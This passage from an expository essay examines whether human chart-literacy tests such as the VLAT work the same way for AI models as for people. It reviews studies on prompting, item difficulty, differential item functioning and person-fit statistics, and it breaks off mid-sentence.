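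Charts-of-Thought is a less clear case. The model still takes every value from the chart, so it does most of what the VLAT is meant to measure. But the prompt supplies the method, and Lee, Kim and Kwon's construct includes interpreting data as well as reading it. Whether choosing a method is part of interpreting is debatable. Still, a general instruction to work carefully seems harmless, while advice written for a particular type of question is closer to coaching.

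The bigger difficulty is that people might benefit too. If they got the same four tasks, with paper and no time limit, and their average rose to 76 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, GPT-4.5's 79.2 percent on the rebuilt items with Charts-of-Thought would put it at about the 58th percentile, not the 80th. If Das and colleagues are right that people already follow these steps, people's scores might rise only a little. A study with a few hundred participants would be enough to find out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 50.17 is good evidence that it could read the VLAT's charts when given detailed instructions, but until someone runs that study, the score has no meaningful percentile in the original norms.

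Applying the rule requires knowing the exact prompt, which many papers leave out. Seto and colleagues reviewed 23 papers, from three 2025 conferences, in which language models answered questions about charts or did other visualization tasks. Twelve papers, including nine of the ten from IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, did not include their prompts.

### Prompt effects in newer models

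Prompts that are supposed to improve a model's reasoning seem to matter less for newer models. Yang and Chen (2025), in *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting*, compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on 107 questions from five sets, including 11 from the VLAT. They chose questions that an early version of GPT-4 had always answered incorrectly. Each model answered every question five times under each of three conditions:

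- with the general instructions from an earlier study;
- with the question alone;
- with a description of the chart's appearance, but not its data, in place of the instructions.

GPT-5 got nearly 80 percent of the VLAT questions right. On questions scored as right or wrong, including the multiple-choice ones, its odds of a right answer were about 4.3 times GPT-4o's. Neither prompt change had a detectable effect on accuracy on those questions, but the descriptions made GPT-5's errors larger on the harder questions that required a number.

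GPT-5.2 Pro's scores in Seto and colleagues' study fit this pattern, varying by only about 2.5 percentage points across the three prompts. Seto and colleagues conclude that specialized prompts are becoming obsolete for this kind of test. That is plausible, because newer models often work through a problem before answering even without being asked. A model that already gets over 90 percent right also has little room to improve.

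But neither study tested Charts-of-Thought or anything very similar. A description of a chart's appearance doesn't make a model extract the data, and a solved example concerns a different chart. A table-making prompt might still help newer models with the few items they miss.

The models that Seto and colleagues tested appear to be the most recent ones evaluated on a full set of VLAT-style items, but the developers have since released newer models. The study of charts that contradict the facts included later models, from spring 2026, but used different items. Telling these models to treat the chart as true made a large difference for some of them, so prompt wording can still matter for recent models.

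Scoring rules can also lower a strong model's score. In Yang and Chen's study, GPT-5 consistently failed only one question from Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's graph test. The question asks for the approximate percentage of cancer deaths caused by three types of cancer. GPT-5 answered 24 instead of the answer key's 25, although Yang and Chen found that 24 matched the bar heights more closely. Brockbank and colleagues gave the same test to people and accepted any answer from 23 to 25 on one question, as the test's developers had specified. If that was the same question, GPT-5 lost a point for an answer that Brockbank and colleagues would have accepted from a person.

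## Which questions are hard for people and for models

If the VLAT works the same way for people and models, the questions that are hard for people should also be hard for models with similar total scores. A model that gets 35 of the 53 questions right should mostly miss the same questions as people who get 35 right.

The total scores have to be similar because the order of difficulty can depend on ability, even on an invariant test. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. At θ = 1, a test taker has an 88 percent chance of answering the steep item correctly and a 62 percent chance on the flat one. At θ = −1, the chances are 12 and 38 percent, so the steep item is now harder. Different items could therefore be hard for a very strong model and an average person without any differential item functioning (DIF).

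Among test takers with similar total scores, a different order of item difficulty for people and models is evidence of differential item functioning (DIF), but a similar order doesn't rule it out. If every item were harder for models by the same amount, the order would match perfectly, but every model would rank too low. A high overall correlation can also hide a few items with severe DIF. For comparison, item-level results from the two samples of people that Brockbank and colleagues tested correlated at 0.96.

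### GPT-4's results by question type

Bendeck and Stasko sorted GPT-4's answers by task. GPT-4 got four of the five items on trends right but only three of the 13 on retrieving a value. On the chart of internet speeds in Asia, it gave the wrong speed for Japan, an item that people found easy. But it correctly counted the countries with slower internet than Thailand, which only 40 percent of people in the VLAT's tryout did.

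This is weak evidence of a reversal of the human order. The Thailand item has almost no correlation with people's total scores, so even people who read charts well often miss it. People also find trends easier than values. In the tryout, they got about 73 percent of the trend items and about 56 percent of the value-retrieval items right. GPT-4 got 80 and 23 percent, a much wider gap.

Luck could explain part of GPT-4's low score on value retrieval. Its total score was about a fifth lower than the average person's. If its chance of getting each value-retrieval item right had also been a fifth lower than the average person's, those chances would have averaged about 45 percent, and it would have got three or fewer right less than one time in ten. But value retrieval was the most striking result among eight task types, and the most extreme of eight results will often look unusual by chance.

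GPT-4's accuracy across difficulty levels matched the human order fairly well. It correctly answered 12 of the 17 items that were easy for people, 10 of the 19 moderate ones and 6 of the 17 hard ones.

### CHART-6

Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*. They combined six tests into a set of 851 items called CHART-6 and gave it to eight models, all now long out of date: GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and seven small open models. Each model answered every item ten times. For five of the tests, the researchers used human answers from earlier studies, including Brockbank and colleagues' data for the VLAT. For the sixth, they recruited 50 people.

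Many of the models' replies were invalid. To be valid, a multiple-choice reply had to match one of the options, and a numerical reply had to contain a single number. The share of valid replies ranged from 32 percent for LLaVA-1.6 to 83 percent for MatCha. The researchers therefore calculated every result twice, once without the invalid replies and once counting them as wrong.

GPT-4V scored 12 percentage points below people on the VLAT whether invalid replies were left out or counted as wrong. On a set of charts from the web, it scored 6 points below people with invalid replies left out and 26 points below with them counted as wrong. An evaluator who reported only one of these two figures could make GPT-4V seem to do nearly as well as people or much worse.

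To compare errors, the researchers calculated the percentage of right answers to each item, separately for people and for each model, and correlated the two lists. They also estimated a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation one could expect given the limited number of people. They split the people into two random halves many times, correlated the halves' results and adjusted for the smaller size of each half. These are the results for GPT-4V, with invalid replies counted as wrong:

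| Test | Items | Correlation with people | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's graph test | 13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI (mostly misleading charts) | 60 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF (bar charts) | 384 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi (bar, line and scatter charts) | 216 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human (charts from the web) | 125 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

GPT-4V had the highest correlation of the eight models on every test under this scoring. Verma and colleagues conclude that all the models' error patterns differed reliably from people's.

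Most individual people's results would also correlate with people's average results less strongly than the noise ceiling. The ceiling compares one large group with another, whereas a model is more like a single test taker. A single person gets each item either right or wrong, so their results can't closely match a list of percentages. If someone had exactly the average person's chance of answering each VLAT item correctly and answered each once, the expected correlation with those averages would be only about 0.54.

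GPT-4V answered ten times, but at a setting that makes a model mostly repeat itself, so the right benchmark for it is probably nearer 0.54 than 1.00. Its correlation was 0.38, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.57. That interval includes 0.54, so the model's errors on the VLAT may have been no more unusual than one person's. A fairer benchmark would be the range of correlations between each person's answers and the average of everyone else's.

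The match also depends on how finely one sorts the items. When the researchers sorted them into six categories, with multiple-choice and numerical versions of three types of task, GPT-4V's averages correlated at 0.94 with people's. Across 19 categories based on chart type, the correlation was 0.40, which could be due to chance. Averages over many items can agree well even when the individual items don't, so a close match between categories is poor evidence against DIF.

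### Newer models on individual items

Seto and colleagues published results for each of their 53 rebuilt items beside people's results on the original VLAT. Claude Opus 4.5 got 29 items right every time, GPT-5.2 Pro 41 and Gemini 3 Flash 34. But each model did badly on a few items. These are some of the largest differences, in percent correct:

| Item | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
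|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, determine a range | 54 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Stacked bar chart, retrieve a value | 38 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Scatterplot, retrieve a value | 85 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| Stacked area chart, find an extreme | 97 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Choropleth map, compare two values | 92 | 96 | 1 | 100 |
| Stacked area chart, compare two values | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude's apparent failures in the first two rows are weak evidence about its chart reading, because the scoring script marked its wordy replies wrong.

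The scatterplot and stacked area rows are more interesting because GPT-5.2 and Gemini had no such trouble with the answer format. Nearly everyone could find the extreme value on the original stacked area chart, yet GPT-5.2 never found it on the rebuilt one. But in the last row, people did worse than chance on a true-false item that all three models got right every time.

Across all the items in the table, the correlation between people's results and the model's is about −0.1 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Scores this high limit how strong the correlation can be, but it would have been about 0.6 if GPT-5.2 had missed the items that people found hardest. If the test were invariant and all items had the same slope, the expected correlation for a test taker with GPT-5.2's total would be roughly 0.3. With 53 items, the standard error is about 0.14, so the difference between 0.3 and −0.1 is unlikely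 to be due to chance.

The main weakness of this comparison is that people and models answered different questions. The rebuilt items may be easier or harder than the originals. When three models from three companies all do badly on a new item, the cause may also be a flaw in its chart or answer key. Giving the rebuilt items to a few hundred people would show which explanation is right.

Prompts can also greatly change which items look hard while the total score stays nearly the same. GPT-5.2's score on the map item rose from 1 percent to 38 percent when the prompt included one solved example, and to 75 percent when the example included the solution steps. Its overall score hardly moved, because the examples affected only a few items.

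The types of question that models tend to get wrong also change from one generation to the next. In a pilot study by Seto and colleagues, ChatGPT fell short of a perfect score on seven of the 13 value-retrieval items, more than for any other task. They predicted that scatterplots and value retrieval would also be hardest for the newer models. In the main study, the models instead had lower-than-average odds of a right answer on stacked area charts, bubble charts and maps, and on items about ranges. GPT-5.2 averaged about 90 percent on value retrieval, the task on which GPT-4 had done worst. DIF in one model is therefore weak evidence of DIF in its successors.

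### Colors, titles and chart types

Researchers can look for the causes of DIF by changing a single feature of a chart and checking whether the change affects people and models equally. Color was one of the first possible causes identified. Eight of the nine VLAT items that GPT-4 omitted were about charts with several colors, and Bendeck and Stasko concluded that the model couldn't reliably tell colors apart.

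Valentim, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Plot Thickens* by redrawing nine of the VLAT's 12 charts. They used ten color palettes, gave each chart a neutral title or a suggestive one, such as "Oil Prices Spike Between April and June", and changed the type of chart where the data allowed. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two models from 2024, answered the VLAT's questions about each of the resulting 380 charts 20 times.

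The palette made no detectable difference. The models averaged between 10.0 and 10.9 right answers out of 20 with each of the ten palettes. Suggestive titles lowered accuracy by about half an answer in 20. The type of chart mattered far more. The models answered 89 percent of the questions about pie charts correctly in all 20 attempts, but only 10 percent of those about stacked bar charts.

Some of that gap exists because stacked bar charts usually show more data. But when the researchers drew the same data in different ways, the models still did clearly better with a line chart than with stacked bars.

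No people answered questions about the 380 charts, so the study can't directly show whether these features affect people and models differently. People's results on the original VLAT suggest that chart type affects both similarly, because people got about 90 percent of the pie chart items right and about 50 percent of the stacked bar items. Color may affect them differently. Valentim and colleagues cite research in which bright or low-contrast palettes made charts harder for people to understand. If a poor palette hurts people but not models, it causes DIF in the models' favor.

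The palette result doesn't mean the models could use color well. Whatever the palette, the reader has to match each segment to the legend, and a model that is bad at this with blue and orange may be equally bad with green and purple.

### Reasons for wrong answers

People and models can also miss the same item for different reasons. This doesn't violate invariance on that item, because invariance concerns only the chance of a right answer, but it makes people and models more likely to perform differently on other items. For example, a chart with bold gridlines will help someone who missed an item because the gridlines were faint, but not someone who misunderstood the question.

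In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classified the reasons for 309 wrong answers by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They rebuilt the VLAT with artificial data, using Hong and colleagues' method, and asked each item with the options in five different orders. The models had to explain each answer in up to five sentences and give the coordinates of the parts of the chart they had used.

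The researchers started from a list of barriers that an earlier study had found in the wrong answers of 120 people. They ended up with four groups:

- *Translation*: the model misunderstands the task or a term in the question.
- *Visual perception*: it misreads a color or value, or uses the wrong part of the chart.
- *Visual reasoning*: it reads the values correctly but compares them wrongly or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow.
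- *Coherence*: its explanation contradicts its answer, or its answer changes with the order of the options.

They describe the first two as shared with people and the last two as specific to machines. In one example, Claude had to count the countries with slower internet than South Korea. It put South Korea's speed at about 14.5 megabits per second, then listed ten countries as slower, including two whose speed it gave as 16.8. It answered 11, and the right answer was 8.

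The claim that two groups are specific to machines needs more support. People also make faulty comparisons and contradict themselves. A study in which each person answers an item once can't show whether people would change their answers if the options were reordered. A model's explanation may also not describe how it reached its answer. Testing the claim would require collecting the same kind of explanations from people on the same items, then having researchers classify all the explanations without knowing which came from models.

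People find pie charts easy, but Claude got only 47 percent of its attempts on them right and Qwen 67 percent. However, the VLAT has just three pie chart items, so Qwen could score 67 percent by missing one of them in all five orders. In Seto and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 got all three right every time. Pie charts are therefore hard for some models and some versions of the questions, but there is no sign of a general weakness.

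### Easy questions that models still miss

The clearest recent evidence that models and people find different questions hard comes from a test that is mostly not about charts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, published the results in November 2026, so the models tested are current or nearly so.

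The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but are meant to be equally hard. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single attempt. But if they answered each question four times, they would get all 16 answers in a family right in only 85.8 percent of families, on average.

Some of this drop comes from requiring every attempt to be right. If each attempt had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and got the other three variants wrong 11 times in total.

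DIF would look like this if people found all four questions equally easy. Nobody knows whether they do, because people answered only the original question in each family.

Kelly and colleagues also compared people and models across broader types of question. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, using at most pen and paper or a plain text editor. They were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76 percent, and most accurate on visual ones, at 84 percent. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98 percent on the mathematical questions and 83 percent on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories.

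These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it and it seemed easy for people. This removed most questions that are easy for both people and models or hard for both, which would have made the correlation less negative. The models' results also come from only the 136 of 315 questions that passed further checks. But the selection can't easily explain why models failed more on visual questions than on mathematical ones, since the same rules applied to both.

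The weakness in vision is relevant to the VLAT, although only seven of the 136 families are about charts. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the wrong answers by cause, and a second model agreed on 84 percent of them.

More reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with mathematical ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, the share of mathematical families it got entirely right rose from 55 to 98 percent, while the share of visual families rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Unlike a person, who can use extra time to look at the picture again, a model that reasons for longer may only be working from the same flawed reading of it.

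### What a ceiling hides

One reply is that the differences are disappearing. The best models now get nearly everything right on tests like the VLAT. If a future model scores 53 out of 53, its score won't show which items are harder for it, so it seems pointless to ask whether some are harder for it than for people.

A perfect score shows that the model can answer those 53 questions, whether or not measurement invariance holds. But a percentile is a claim about the ability to read charts, and the items can work very differently for people and for models even when the model's score is high.

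In the earlier 50-item example, half of the items were harder for the model by 2, and its expected score at θ = 0 was 15.5, compared with 25 for a person of the same ability. If both have θ = 5 instead, the person has a 99.3 percent chance of answering each item correctly, and the model has the same chance on half of the items and a 95.3 percent chance on the rest. Their expected scores are 49.7 and 48.6. The DIF is unchanged, but the gap has shrunk from 9.5 points to about one, which is too small to notice in a single sitting.

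Two changes to the test would reveal it:

- *Harder items.* If every item became harder by 5 for both of them, perhaps because the charts were more crowded, the person would again score 25 and the model 15.5.
- *More attempts.* The chance of getting an item right 16 times in a row, if the attempts are independent, is 90 percent for the person. For the model, it is 46 percent on the items with DIF.

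The second change resembles Kelly and colleagues' requirement that all 16 answers be right. Under that requirement, Claude Opus 5.5 was 29.4 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.6 points on single attempts. The larger gap makes small differences in the models' error rates easier to see, but it adds no information about their chance of answering correctly on a single attempt.

GPT-5.2 lost about 9 percent of the available marks on the rebuilt VLAT, and two items accounted for over 40 percent of that loss: the extreme on the stacked area chart and the comparison on the map. More than 90 percent of people had answered the original versions correctly. If a newer model got both right, its total would rise by less than four percentage points, but the most visible sign that the order of difficulty differs between people and models would be gone. The newer model might be better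 at reading such charts in general, or only at reading those two. Finding out which would require testing both the model and people on harder charts of the same kinds.

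## Whether invariance can be tested on AI models

GPT-5.2 missed rebuilt versions of VLAT items that nearly everyone gets right in their original form, which suggests that some items work differently for people and models. To confirm this, a researcher would normally run a formal test of measurement invariance, such as the likelihood-ratio test for differential item functioning (DIF) or a comparison of factor models. These tests compare two samples of test takers, but nobody has settled what would count as a sample of AI models.

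### What counts as one test taker

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary slightly, or a population in which each reply comes from a new individual. Researchers have treated models both ways. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) still call the question open.

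Running one model many times is the easiest way to get many rows of data, but it only measures the same test taker repeatedly. Suppose 73 of every 100 people at some level of θ get an item right. Each person might have a 73 percent chance of getting it right, or 73 might always get it right and the other 27 never. The data look the same in both cases because each person answered once. If the second is closer to the truth, asking one of these people 100 times would give about 100 right answers or about none. The same could be true of a model. GPT-5.2 got 41 of the 53 rebuilt items right in all 120 attempts, which is good evidence about GPT-5.2 but poor evidence about other models of the same ability.

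Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n models each take a test m times, and two runs of the same model correlate at ρ, the data are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent test takers. Twenty runs of six models make 120 rows. With ρ at 0.9, they are worth 6.6 test takers, and even with ρ at 0.5, only 11.4.

Different models aren't fully independent either. Models from the same company tend to share training data and methods, so if five of them misread stacked area charts, they may well do so for the same reason.

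A comparison of factor models needs the most test takers. Even with a single factor, a researcher has to estimate 53 loadings, 53 intercepts and 53 error variances for the VLAT in each group. The loadings come from the correlations between 1,378 pairs of items. Even if the items were unrelated, about 69 of these pairs would show a correlation beyond ±0.4 in a sample of 25 AI models. With fewer than 54 AI models, the standard fit statistics can't be calculated, because the results on some items are an exact combination of the results on others. Items that every AI model gets right are no use either, because they don't correlate with anything.

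A DIF test on a single item is less demanding. Suppose half of 200 people at some ability level get an item right, but only a quarter of 25 models at that level do. The standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a gap of 25 points but miss one of 10. But finding 25 unrelated models at the same level would be hard.

### Personality questionnaires

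Most studies of whether human tests work for models have used questionnaires about personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Without further instructions, the models' answers varied too little between runs for a factor analysis. The researchers therefore told each model to imitate 100 people, each described briefly, such as a vegan who practices yoga and works in marketing.

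They then fitted a five-factor model, in which each question depends on one trait. A good fit would have a fit index of at least 0.95 and an error of at most 0.06.

| Test takers | Reliability (alpha) | Comparative fit index | Error of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

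Llama 2 had the highest reliability and the worst fit. Its answers to the questions on each trait were highly consistent with each other, but they didn't follow the pattern that the five traits would predict.

The model didn't fit people well either (the human fit figures come from a similar questionnaire), so a poor fit alone doesn't show that language models are different. A more detailed model, with three sub-traits for each trait and an extra factor for a general tendency to agree, had a roughly acceptable fit for people, but the calculation never reached a solution for the language models. Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire is not invariant. They didn't compare loadings and intercepts between the groups, because that only makes sense if the same factor model fits both.

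This is reasonable evidence that the questionnaire doesn't work for these three models the way it does for people. But 100 personas played by GPT-4 are a sample of descriptions, not of models, and different descriptions might have given different loadings.

One cause of the poor fit was that the models tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. On a second questionnaire, they often agreed both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency on a five-point scale. It averaged close to zero among about a million people, but was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for the other two models.

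Meyer and colleagues worked out how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They treated each of 56 models as one respondent, gave it a 300-item personality questionnaire, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Their equation for an answer is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the middle of the scale, b is the respondent's bias toward one end of it, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a statement that describes the trait and −1 for one that describes its opposite. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone with θ = 4 and no bias averages 4 on the first kind of statement and 2 on the second. Someone with θ = 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both.

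Differences in the trait therefore push the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. If the averages correlate at ρ across respondents, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance among respondents. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the variance among people and 84 percent among models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variance among people and 81 to 90 percent among models.

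The 56 models include several sizes from the same families, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. But the correlations were positive for models and negative for people on all five traits, and a smaller effective sample is unlikely to explain that difference. The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, were less biased than the other models but still more biased than the average person.

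In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. The scores still didn't show the human structure, as four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new questions about things that models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. Contreras found five factors in half of the runs, weighting each run by 1/15 so that each model counted once. The same factors appeared in the other half, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this agreement mainly shows that the models answered consistently.

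A better check was to drop one developer at a time and repeat the analysis. Most of the structure remained, but without OpenAI's four models, the wordiness factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, where 0.95 or more would count as equivalent. A strict five-factor model also fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.53. The AI models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior.

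Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a suitable sample of models. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded a question, but much less so when they reversed the order of the options. They also compared the scores with the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters for men and women. Models that scored higher for sexism and racism tended to show less sexism and racism in these tasks.

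### Why ability tests are different

These results don't settle whether an ability test is invariant. A VLAT item has a right answer, so a model can't get a high score by agreeing with everything or describing itself flatteringly. Some personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", also presuppose a human life, whereas a model can read the height of a bar. And models differ far more in ability than they seem to in personality, so there is more variation to analyze.

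Response bias can still affect an ability test. Suppose a model can read the charts for half of the VLAT's 16 true-false items and answers "true" to the rest. It correctly answers every item whose answer is "true" and, on average, half of those whose answer is "false". If the 16 answers were evenly split, it would get 12 right on average, the same as if it had guessed at random on the items it couldn't read. If 12 of the 16 answers were "true", it would average 14.

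Shuffling the options removes the advantage of preferring a certain letter, but not a preference for the word "true". A researcher could detect that preference with a version of Meyer and colleagues' method, by comparing a model's accuracy on items where the correct answer is "true" with its accuracy on items where it is "false". Better chart reading raises both accuracies, while a preference for "true" raises the first and lowers the second.

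### Personas on the VLAT

In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Swaroop Panda tried to get varied test takers from one model by giving it personas for the VLAT itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a person with low, medium or high visualization literacy. The prompt for the "low" persona described someone who rarely sees charts, struggles with most types and sometimes picks whatever stands out. Claude answered each item ten times as each persona and ten times without one. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

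| Task | "Low" persona | "High" persona | No persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a value | 93 | 88 | 76 | 56 |
| Determine a range | 85 | 67 | 60 | 46 |
| Find a trend or correlation | 93 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Find clusters | 50 | 50 | 33 | 74 |

Claude did better on values and ranges with the "low" persona than with the "high" one. These results combine two versions of the test, one with images of the charts and one with written descriptions that included the data. The descriptions made the test easy, and Claude got at least 97 percent of those questions right with every persona. With images alone, it got 75 percent right with both the "low" and "high" personas, 73 percent with the "medium" one, and 69 percent without a persona. People got about 65 percent right.

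Panda designed the "low" persona to represent roughly the bottom 16 percent of people, who get at most 27 items right. With images, the persona got about 40 right, which would put it in the top quarter. The personas also did not reproduce which items separate weak human readers from strong ones. Across items, the gap between the "high" and "low" personas correlated at −0.08 with how well the item separates people.

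An invariance test needs test takers with different levels of the trait. Giving Claude personas changed some of its answers but not its overall ability to read charts, so the personas would be useless as a sample. Claude's item difficulties were also closer to people's without a persona (a rank correlation of 0.44) than with one (0.23 to 0.31).

Panda tested only one model, and others may be better at playing a weak reader. But greater capability doesn't necessarily help. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to answer science questions at different levels of ability. On a measure of how consistently accuracy rose with the requested ability, GPT-4 scored 0.74 and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.86.

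Simulated people also differ depending on which model simulates them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared simulated people that four models produced from demographic descriptions, using a 44-item personality questionnaire. For every pair of models, the loadings differed significantly on 16 to 22 of the 44 items. If simulated test takers from two models aren't comparable, a researcher can't treat either set as representative of models in general or of people.

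### A common factor among models

Another approach is to test whether scores on different tasks are correlated across many real models. Among people, such correlations are the usual argument for a general ability. They would be unsurprising among models too, since a larger model with more training tends to be better at most tasks.

The pattern can look stronger or weaker depending on which models a researcher includes. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), tests correlate only when their items vary enough in difficulty to produce differences within the population. Suppose two chart tests correlate at 0.9 across models ranging from tiny to very large. Among only the strongest models, the standard deviation of scores on the first test might be 30 percent as large. The correlation would then fall to about 0.53, even though the tests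 and the models had not changed. A collection with many weak models can therefore make a general factor look stronger than it is among the models that people use.

A general factor in both groups would also be weak evidence that the groups are comparable. Scores on different tasks could correlate among people because they differ in schooling and practice, and among models because they differ in size and training data. Even if the loadings were identical, the intercepts could differ, and a separate factor analysis of each group would not detect this.

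Another approach is to fit people and AI systems together, as *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) does for general knowledge questions. It starts from a logistic curve with the same slope for every question. Each question also has the same difficulty for people and AI systems, so this approach assumes invariance and doesn't test it. The study then gives each test taker several skills instead of one, so that people and AI systems can be strong on different kinds of question. This probably describes them better, but it makes a single ranking harder to defend, because an AI system could be at the 90th percentile on one skill and the 20th on another.

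Formal DIF tests can be run with models as the test takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on two sets of questions in English and other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48 percent of the items in each language showed significant DIF relative to English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the average was 32 percent. The average shift in difficulty over all tested items was enough to change the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. DIF can therefore be common and large on tests with right answers, even when all the test takers are models. But the study compared languages, and doesn't show how the same items would work for people.

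### Person-fit statistics

If a sample of models is hard to define, a researcher can instead ask whether one model's pattern of right and wrong answers would be unusual for a person with the same total score. *Person-fit statistics* answer this question. *PerFit* (Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen, 2016) explains that they check whether one test taker's answers conform to a given item response model or to the answers of a group.

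One of the simplest is the number of *Guttman errors*, G. To calculate it:

1. Put the items in order from easiest to hardest, based on people's results.
2. Count the pairs in which the test taker got the easier item wrong and the harder one right.
3. Divide by the largest possible number of such pairs, which is the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones. The result, G*, ranges from 0 to 1.

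Here are four ways to get three out of six items right, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Answers, from easiest to hardest item | G | G* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 9 | 1 |

The third row has five errors. The first item is wrong and three harder ones are right, which makes three errors. The third item is wrong and two harder ones are right, which makes two more. If correctness were unrelated to item difficulty, G* would average 0.5.

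People make some Guttman errors too, so the next step is to compare the model's G* with the G* values of people who had about the same total score. If the model's G* is higher than 99 percent of theirs, its answers probably don't follow the human pattern. The statistic doesn't show why, but *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions as possible reasons on a mathematics test.

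If item difficulties follow a bell curve, GPT-5.2's correlation of about −0.1 with people's results corresponds to a G* of roughly 0.6, compared with roughly 0.2 for the correlation of 0.3 expected under invariance. But this estimate is rough because GPT-5.2 got so few items wrong, and the model answered the rebuilt items while people answered the originals.

Brockbank and colleagues have published people's answers to the original items, so a researcher would only need one model's answers to the same 53 questions to make a comparison. If the model has memorized some of the items, though, that could also produce an unusual pattern.

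G* is uninformative for a model with a perfect score and, like a DIF analysis, can't detect when every item is harder for a model by the same amount.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) used G, G* and two related statistics to look for students who cheat with chatbots. Their data came from 931 high-school students who took a 22-question chemistry test and over 4,800 applicants who answered 20 mathematics questions from a university entrance exam. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took both tests 20 times.

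All three chatbots had significantly more unusual patterns than people, on both tests and by all four statistics. The significance is overstated, because the analysis treats 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 separate students. Still, the result held for three chatbots from different companies on two very different tests, which is fairly good evidence that it isn't specific to one model. The chatbots also differed significantly from one another, which is a reason not to treat "AI models" as a single group.

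### A DIF test between students and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, formally tests invariance between people and models on questions with right answers. The researchers believe it is the first study to apply differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to chatbots. They used the same chemistry test and 40 mathematics questions from the entrance exam. Six chatbots, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times.

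For each item, they fitted the equation

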